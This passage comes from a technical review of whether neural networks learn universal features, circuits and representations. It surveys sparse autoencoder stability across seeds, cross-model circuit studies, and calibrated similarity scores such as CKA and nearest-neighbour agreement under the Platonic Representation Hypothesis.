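Physicists avoid most of this difficulty because their theory specifies in advance which quantities to compare. When helium and the XY model gave slightly different values of ν, physicists could not restore agreement by switching to a coarser quantity.

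For networks that add modulo a prime, the frequencies can be treated like the critical temperature, which may differ between systems in the same universality class. Relabelling the numbers turns one frequency into another, so there is a principled reason to ignore the difference. This reason doesn't apply to the irreps of S5, because no relabelling that preserves the group turns one into another. There is also no agreed reason to treat a disc and a torus as the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a linear projection of the torus and suggest that universality might allow for such projections. That definition may be right, but they proposed it after seeing which shapes the networks had learned.

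### From small tasks to large models

These experiments can refute general claims more easily than they can establish them. If networks that differ only in their seeds learn different irreducible representations of S5, strong universality can't be a general law of training. It could still hold for large models because, as Huh and colleagues argue, learning many tasks at once might leave fewer alternatives. A network trained only on addition modulo 59 has no other task to constrain its choice of frequencies.

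Large language models contain circuits related to those in small networks, but the small networks don't reliably predict which algorithm a large model will use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. The model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours, instead of a separate mechanism for each cycle. Training a network only on addition modulo 12 would not favor base-10 arithmetic. The larger model presumably learned it because its training text is full of decimal numbers.

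The S5 studies also give reason for caution about the methods used to explain networks. Two teams reached incompatible conclusions about the same network design, and a third could account for only about half of its networks, even though the researchers could run every possible input, knew the algebra of the task and had only one hidden layer to explain. Researchers studying large language models have none of these advantages.

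## Comparisons of neurons, features and circuits in trained models

To compare two large trained networks, researchers pair up their parts, choose a rule for what counts as a match, and report how many parts match. The result depends on the rule and the tool used to extract the parts, as well as on the networks.

### Neurons

Neurons are the easiest parts to compare because they don't have to be extracted first. Researchers can run two networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations of each neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Yixuan Li and colleagues did this in 2015 with image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks, while others had none. Groups of neurons often spanned the same subspace even when the individual neurons did not match.

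In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of GPT-2 language models trained from different random seeds. Only about 1% to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning they consistently fired on the same inputs as a counterpart in the other models.

That figure may say little about features, because superposition can hide them from a comparison of neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how large the effect can be. Suppose that two networks represent exactly the same features, which are uncorrelated and equally strong. In one network each neuron adds two features, grouped as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on. In the other the groups are (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. The best-matched neurons have only one feature in common, so their correlation is

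(1/√2) × (1/√2) = 1/2

If two networks learn the same features, but one gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the highest correlation between neurons across the two networks is 1/√n, or 0.58 for n = 3. A strict correlation threshold would find no shared neurons.

Longon and colleagues also trained small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, two networks trained from different seeds both represented nearly all the features but combined them differently, and almost no neuron in one had a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other. Comparing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the match sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the match for those with 8, possibly because those two networks had stored fewer features in common. Comparing autoencoder features also raised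 the match in the deeper layers of image classifiers trained from different seeds. The GPT-2 figure could therefore greatly underestimate how many features those models share.

### Features in two architectures

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared features in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention and carries information forward in an internal state that it updates at each token (a word or piece of a word). Both models learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, and split it into the same tokens.

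The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of each model, then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they recorded its highest correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer. These correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95. Neurons compared in the same way showed almost no similarity.

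| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Architecture, model seed and autoencoder seed | 0.74 |
| Model seed and autoencoder seed | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder seed only | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the score only slightly more than changing the seed did. Matched features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 5 of 12 in Pythia usually matched one near layer 10 of 24 in Mamba.

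The strongest matches, however, were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Any model that processes these tokens has to distinguish them, so such matches are weak evidence that the models learned the same things. The correlations of more complex features mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. The paired features often had the same theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. The matching rule is also lenient, because it picks the best match for each Pythia feature from about 590,000 Mamba features and allows several Pythia features to have the same partner.

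### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The last number in the table is the most worrying. Those autoencoders were given the same activations from the same model, so a perfectly repeatable method would have scored 1.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is its entry in the dictionary, and an encoder direction, which is used to detect it in the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a feature shared if it had the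 same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that autoencoders differing only in their random seed shared only 42% of their features when trained on Pythia. Across nine such autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

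Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written explanation of this feature scored 0.87 out of 1 for distinguishing text that activated the feature from text that did not. A dictionary can therefore lack meaningful features that another contains. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

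Earlier work had found more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work on GPT-2 in which seeds shared over 90% of their features. Those dictionaries were smaller, and their training penalised the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). Paulo and Belrose mostly trained TopK dictionaries, which keep only the k largest activations for each input. They found that L1 dictionaries were more stable and that larger dictionaries shared fewer features.

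This instability limits what the comparison of Pythia and Mamba can show. If the two models had exactly the same features, the method would probably still score only about 0.81, so 0.74 is close to the highest score it could have given. One can't determine from this experiment how many of the failed matches are due to the autoencoders. One also can't conclude that the models agree almost completely, because the comparison omits any feature that the autoencoders miss in both models.

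The 0.81 and the 42% both describe autoencoders for Pythia-160M, but neither can be used to correct the other because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues averaged correlations, allowed features to share partners and used the more stable L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose counted one-to-one matches above a threshold.

### How far better methods help

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should measure it routinely. They paired features one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities of the decoder directions. TopK dictionaries for language models scored about 0.80. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the average can be high even when many features lack a close match. If 60% of the features matched at 0.97 and the other 40% at 0.55, the average would also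 be about 0.80. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) gives a real example from dictionaries of two sizes for a model that processes molecules. In the deeper layers the average similarity was about 0.90, but only 55% to 65% of the features in the smaller dictionary had a counterpart above 0.9 in the larger one.

Song and colleagues also adapted a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose that every activation vector is a combination of at most k dictionary directions, and that no two different combinations of this kind give the same vector. Any two such dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must then be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features, provided that the data are varied enough. For a dictionary of F features, the theorem guarantees this with a suitable set of

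k × C(F, k)²

examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F. Song and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with F = 16 and k = 3, for which the formula gives 3 × 560² = 940,800. In practice 50,000 examples were enough for TopK autoencoders to recover the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, the formula gives about 10^363 examples. Real autoencoders may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and they never reconstruct activations perfectly.

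In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, to find which features fail to reappear. They counted a feature as present in another dictionary if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

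The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones, and their explanations more often described surface patterns such as particular strings of letters. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their less frequent firing.

Together, the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the circle of months, each run can learn different axes for the same plane. The researchers acknowledge that this may not be the cause of every unstable feature in a real model.

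Results for the same layer of GPT-2 show that stability depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
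| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable dictionary was also the least accurate, but JumpReLU matched the accuracy of the best TopK dictionary with a third as many unstable features. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%. The researchers had more success when they pooled features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly retrained. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and explained nearly as much variance as the originals.

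Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder in *Beyond SAEs* with a method that searches for the best sparse combination for each activation vector separately. The resulting dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average for six types of autoencoder. That average is easier to beat than the best of the six, but results like these suggest that much of the instability comes from the tool and that better tools can reduce it.

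Some of the stability must come from the trained model, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across seeds. Automatic explanations of those features could still score well, so a feature can be interpretable even if the model didn't learn it.

### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on several models at once, which avoids matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features. The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance that separate dictionaries explained. Features read from one model explained an average of 75% of the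 variance in another model, compared with 80% in the model they came from.

These models evidently share a lot of information that a sparse code can express. But training explicitly rewards features that reconstruct the other models' activations, so some of the agreement follows from the objective. Ognev and colleagues conclude only that such a dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

Related tools called crosscoders also learn one dictionary for several models, usually to find differences between them. The proportion of shared features in a crosscoder can be biased in either direction, so it isn't a neutral measure of universality. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the standard objective favours shared features over exclusive ones, because a shared feature can reduce the error for both models. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*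 (2026), an L1 penalty can instead make shared features look specific to one model.

### Equivalence up to rotation

Cosine similarity is a natural way to compare two dictionaries of the same model. But separately trained models have separate activation spaces, so there is no obvious reason for a direction in one to correspond to the same coordinates in the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026) proposes that features recur only up to a rotation, and tests this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m and on a tiny transformer that processes nested brackets.

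Jordan McCann trained an autoencoder on a Pythia model from one random seed and applied it to the activations of models from other seeds. In most layers, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then calculated the rotation that best aligned the activations of each pair of models at each layer. With the activations rotated this way, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the models appear to share no preferred orientation.

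Allowing a rotation weakens the universality claim only a little in principle, because the features could still match one to one after the rotation, as strong universality requires. One can reasonably treat the rotation as a choice of coordinates, as in the identifiability theorems.

Under the proposal, knowing a feature's direction in one model helps researchers find it in another in practice only after they have run both models on the same inputs and fitted the rotation. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, did not transfer between Pythia seeds without a correction. The proposal also doesn't require the models' weights to match. In the bracket transformer, even after the best alignment that McCann could find, the effects of removing components from one network predicted the effects in another only moderately well, with correlations of 0.52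 to 0.69. Two models could therefore have equivalent features but connect them differently.

The evidence that individual features match after the rotation is also weaker than the reconstruction scores suggest. In the bracket transformer, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so a rotation that aligned only the covariances could restore most of the reconstruction. A better test is whether a feature fires on the same inputs in both models. Across the layers of Pythia, the average correlation after rotation was between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of the features had a correlation above 0.5, which is a fairly loose standard for a match. Before rotation, the highest share in any layer was 8%, so the rotation clearly matters.

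One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. When each seed had its own dictionary, the decoder directions of different seeds matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers, without any rotation. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so dictionaries for randomly rotated spaces should match poorly. McCann explains why the encoders fail to transfer but not why the decoders agree. Perhaps the dictionaries started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose suspected a similar problem in a study of Gemma 2 in which all the autoencoders had started from the same seed. Whatever the cause, high cosine similarity between decoders is poor evidence of universality if the dictionaries don't work on each other's models.

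### Circuits across model families

The best-known candidate for a universal circuit component in language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists induction heads among several components that researchers had found in more than one language model, but calls the evidence on circuit universality mixed.

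Wang and colleagues found a similar induction circuit in Mamba, except that Mamba often stores information about a token one position late. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), which covers Mamba's family of models, reports larger differences in how architectures retrieve information from earlier in a text.

Transformers can also differ among themselves. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 study, examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. In the Qwen family, a few attention heads write the relevant signal, and this structure is much the same across model sizes. In models from other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. Models in one family usually have similar designs and training data, so their agreement is weak evidence for universality. The disagreement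 between families is more informative because the task is so simple that one might have expected a common solution.

*What, Where, and How* compares which concepts have their own circuits in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each programming construct, such as a "for" loop, it identifies the neurons that fire in every prompt containing the construct, then measures the fraction of them that do not also respond to the keyword elsewhere, such as in a comment. The two models' rankings of the constructs by this fraction had a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but this doesn't show that the circuits perform the same computation. The fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

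The strongest positive result comes from vision. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained a shared sparse dictionary across the layers of two large vision models. For each image class (e.g. "rabbit"), they reduced each model's circuit to the features it needed and kept those that appeared in both circuits. A few hundred shared features per pair of models were enough to produce 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second model.

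These percentages are relative to the accuracy of the extracted circuits, which may differ from that of the whole model. Learning the dictionary jointly may also favour shared features, as with crosscoders. Both models contained hundreds of other features that only one model's circuit used. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to the models weighting the same concepts differently. The result is better evidence for partial universality of circuits than matching pictures of neurons are, because the shared features were enough to do the task.

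### Circuits that change between runs

Circuit discovery has a problem similar to the seed problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D ... A B C. Their method removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. They ran it on common words, rare words, two groups of intermediate frequency and a mixture, with three fresh sets of data for each.

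They then took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and measured how much of the full circuit's accuracy this shared core retained.

| Model | Overlap between two runs on the same condition | Accuracy retained by the shared core | Accuracy on another run's data, relative to own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 71% | 0.99 |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 67% | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 53% | 1.00 |
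| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 45% | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 14% | 1.02 |

The core is shared between groups of words within one model, not between models, so the fall from 71% to 14% does not show that larger models have less in common with each other. It also does not show that the larger models treat rare and common words differently. Even two runs on the same condition in Pythia-1.4b shared only 38.5% of their combined connections, yet each circuit worked as well on the other run's data as on its own.

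A more likely explanation is that larger models have more redundant routes, and the method keeps different ones on different runs. When Makou and colleagues included every connection found in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. Connections found for only one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups almost as much as on that group. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

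Circuit tests can also hide this variation, because researchers often keep every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections. In Pythia-1.4b, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points.

Two models can therefore have different circuit diagrams and still use the same mechanism. This weakens arguments against universality based only on lists of connections. This point applies less clearly to the study of number comparison, which found that information appeared at different depths. Connections in models with different numbers of layers and heads don't correspond directly, so comparing what the components do is more useful. In all four larger Pythia models, heads with the induction pattern were concentrated in the shared core, and in Pythia-1.4b the core contained all 25 of them. This is good evidence that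 the copying circuit recurs across sizes, although all the models belong to one family and were trained on the same text.

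## Comparisons of whole representations

Researchers can also compare the whole representations of two networks, without building a dictionary of features or matching neurons. They run both networks on the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. This works even when one network reads text and the other classifies photographs. But the similarity scores are biased, and several papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much similarity remains after correcting for the biases.

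### Two kinds of score

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairwise similarities. For n inputs, one subtracts the average activation vector and makes an n × n table K of the inner products between the first network's vectors. A table L does the same for the second network. The score is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

It equals 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged.

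The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only each input's nearest neighbours. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all inputs.

The two scores can differ greatly. In this example, each network places six inputs along a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
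| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with k = 1 the neighbour score is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because animals are closer to vehicles in one network and to fruit in the other.

### The Platonic measurements

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only "a very weak trend" towards agreement between models. They switched to comparing each input's 10 nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They then compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and found that models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks agreed more with each other.

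"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with vision models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model. It tested three families of language models against five kinds of vision models and reported, for each pair of models, the highest similarity score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. Similarity was highest for CLIP models, which had learned from images paired with text, and it fell when those models were trained further on image classification.

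The scores reached only 0.16. On average, then, an image and its caption had 1.6 of their ten neighbours in common. If the neighbours were random, the expected score would be

k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023 ≈ 0.01

The agreement is therefore about 16 times the chance level but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap comes from noise or from real differences between the models.

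### Why larger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA and similar scores rise with the size of the models even when their representations are unrelated. Suppose that two representations of n inputs have d_x and d_y neurons, and that every activation is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other is 0. In a sample, though, it is never exactly 0, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). Apart from a constant, the numerator of CKA is the sum of these squares over all pairs of neurons, which averages

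d_x d_y / (n − 1)

Gröger and colleagues call this the interaction energy. The denominator of CKA grows too, but not fast enough to cancel it. For Gaussian noise, the resulting score is approximately

CKA ≈ √[d_x/(n + d_x) × d_y/(n + d_y)]

The table applies this formula to a vision model with 768 neurons per layer and language models of increasing width, with n = 1,024.

| Width of language model | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
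|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of unrelated noise | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Neighbour score of unrelated noise, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Larger language models are usually both wider and more capable, so this rise could easily be mistaken for convergence. Real representations have a lower baseline than the table suggests, because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. Using more inputs also lowers the baseline, and with 100,000 the last CKA value in the table would be about 0.02. The neighbour score avoids the problem because its chance level depends on k and n but not on width.

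Reporting the best pair of layers inflates the score further. If the chance scores for single pairs have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant, equal to √2 for normally distributed scores. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers, so the maximum could be up to 3.4σ above the mean. With 40 and 80 layers there are 3,200 pairs, and the limit rises to 4.0σ. Neighbouring layers are similar to each other, which makes the actual increase smaller. But it adds to the effect of width, since deeper models are often wider as well.

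### What null calibration leaves

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs, so that each image goes with a random caption, and repeat the whole analysis. They use the same shuffle for every layer and again take the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a distribution of scores that could arise by chance. With τ as the 95th percentile of that distribution, the calibrated score is

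(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. For example, a CKA of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.62 becomes 0.21, and a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. In tests on artificial data, unrelated representations scored zero after calibration at every width.

They then repeated the comparison of language and vision models with 204 pairs of models and the original number of images, and calculated how strongly each kind of score correlated with the language models' capability. Procrustes distance, in the table below, measures how far apart two representations remain after the rotation that best aligns them.

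| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global similarity largely disappears, while the trend in neighbours is real. Models also did not agree on the distances to nearby inputs. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on a common geometry. A comparison of video and language models gave the same pattern, although the trend in neighbours appeared only for the two largest video models.

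The correction is convincing for CKA, but Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on nearest neighbours, and that result survived. Some global convergence may also remain, since a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. However, shuffling tests only whether two representations are related at all. An image model and a language model would pass even if their representations had nothing in common except that both separated animals from other inputs.

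### Whether the surviving agreement is local

Neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, published in September 2026, separates these two differences with a global score that ignores exact distances. Each network's representation has a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that the two networks' trees share, which would be about 2/n, or 0.002, for unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs.

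Agreement on these links survived calibration and generally increased with model capability, as agreement on neighbours did. The researchers then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the networks:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

The tolerance τ sets how quickly a link's weight falls as its lengths diverge, with no sharp cutoff. A link whose lengths differ by 1% has a weight of 0.99 if τ = 1, 0.37 if τ = 0.01, and almost zero if τ = 0.0001. As τ fell, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened, for both neighbours and trees. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, at both scales, but much less on the distances between them.

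This is a fair criticism of the Aristotelian hypothesis, with two reservations. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the global score partly measures local structure. The strictest setting also requires distances to match to about one part in 10,000, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks.

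Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise the more serious problem that the neighbours may not be very close. The ten nearest of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1% of a small, varied collection. If the collection contains only a few pictures of cars, two models can agree on a car's neighbours because there is nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-duplicates.

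| Collection searched | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 image–caption pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million image–caption pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level for 15 million pairs, so the representations are clearly related. But two identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size. Some decline is natural when there are many near-ties, but pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept roughly the same score as the collection grew, so the decline between text and images is unlikely to be just a flaw in the measure. In a large collection, a vision model might retrieve cars in the same pose while a language model retrieves captions about the same make of car.

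Agreement between text and images also remained stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. On this view, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was already coarse. They also found that the trend with language-model strength levelled off for recent models and became much weaker in a collection of a million pairs. Richer captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement, so missing detail in the captions probably isn't the whole explanation.

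### Shared attributes and shared effects

The shared-attribute theory of Bangachev and colleagues, described earlier, offers an explanation for this pattern. In their model, the similarity between two objects depends on their shared attributes, with two sources of error. The attribute directions are not quite perpendicular, and limited training data adds noise.

Suppose each object has ten equally strong attributes and the two errors together change a similarity by at most 0.1. Two breeds of dog that share eight attributes then have a similarity between 0.7 and 0.9 in every network. A dog shares no attributes with a spoon or a lorry, so both similarities lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and which is larger can differ between networks. The model may also explain why agreement falls in a collection of millions of objects. Many of them share nine or ten attributes with the query, and their order depends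 on the errors and on how strongly each network weights each attribute.

Bangachev and colleagues also propose that part of the effect of width is genuine. Wider networks have room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, which reduces the first error, and the dictionaries they extracted from 30 models fit this prediction. Calibration should not remove a genuine similarity of this kind, because shuffling the inputs would destroy it. Most of the trend in CKA disappeared after calibration, however, so the effect is probably small compared with the chance baseline. They also found that subtracting each model's average vector and scaling all vectors to the same length consistently increased agreement, so some differences between models are easy to remove.

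All these scores compare how networks represent inputs, but two networks with similar representations could still use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) tests this by finding, for each word, the direction in a layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. It does the same for each class in an image classifier. The directions in language and vision models mostly matched after a single rotation fitted on only some of the words.

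They also took the direction for a word from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed the object that the model reported in that region and nowhere else. Such an intervention is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the matched direction has the expected effect. But the receiving model had also learned from text, so the experiment doesn't test a purely visual network. The directions also correspond to single words, so the two models' representations could match for broad categories but differ within them.

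### A comparison of 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, break whole representations into parts to see what the models agree on. They ran 162 models on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and recorded the activations of the second-to-last layer. For each model they made a table S of the similarities between photographs, and approximated it as

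S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, a list of how strongly every photograph expresses some property. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things. Because the dimensions refer to photographs instead of neurons, one can compare them directly between models.

For each pair of models, the researchers matched the dimensions one to one and measured their agreement by squared cosine similarity. They calibrated this measure by shuffling the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models. Across 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the factorization on the same model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were well below the highest expected score.

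The table gives the average universality of trained networks and several baselines.

| Representation | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because about 5% of chance matches pass the threshold and the method sets the rest to zero. The low scores for pixels and untrained networks show that trained networks share something they have learned. But in the last row, untrained networks of 79 designs agreed with each other slightly more than the trained ones did. Wide random networks also have similar kernels. Agreement between networks therefore does not by itself show that they have learned anything, and one also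 has to check that untrained networks don't match the trained ones.

Volunteers looked at the photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear shared property for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a visual property such as colour. This fits the finding that models share broad categories. But removing a universal dimension damaged the approximation of S about as much as removing a model-specific one. The parts that models don't share are therefore about as large as the parts they do, and people find them much harder to interpret.

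Neither size nor accuracy predicted how universal a model's dimensions were. Universality had a correlation of 0.08 with the number of parameters and −0.04 with the models' ranking by accuracy on ImageNet. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement rose with capability among 78 vision models, though their set included many small networks trained on synthetic images, and their measure of capability covered 19 tasks. Agreement may rise as networks go from poor to competent and then level off.

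The evidence on training is also mixed. Twenty-five networks with the same design and data, each trained on one narrow visual task, had low universality. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and those trained on simple image-processing tasks scored lowest. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with about 0.10 for similar networks trained on varied objects. These results support the argument that broad training leads to convergence. Larger data sets and different architectures made no statistically significant difference, but some of these comparisons used few models. The comparison of ImageNet with a larger version of it used only six models for each data set, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

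### The link to primate vision

Mahner and colleagues also used each model's dimensions to predict recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better (correlation 0.74). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions also made better predictions than the other half.

The results were similar for human judgments, in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. More universal models predicted these choices more accurately, with a correlation of 0.76. The universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of the choices and the model-specific half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Further training to match human similarity judgments made eight of nine models more universal.

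Among untrained networks, which serve as a control, agreement with each other barely correlated with how well they predicted the macaque recordings (0.06). The link to the cortex therefore depends on what networks learn. For human choices, the correlation among untrained networks was still 0.67, so image statistics and network design may explain part of the link to human choices.

One explanation is that brains and networks both learn the structure of the visual world. Another is that people pushed the networks towards human concepts by choosing the photographs, the object categories and most of the training tasks. The link to universality remained after the researchers controlled for how closely each model's dimensions followed object categories, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. But they acknowledge that most of their models were designed for tasks that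 people find useful. Networks trained on scenes or tasks with little relevance to people would be a better test.

### What the scores can show about features

A calibrated score above zero is good evidence that two networks represent some of the same information, but much weaker evidence about their individual features. The table gives the CKA for three simple cases in which the features are uncorrelated and there are enough inputs to make chance agreement negligible.

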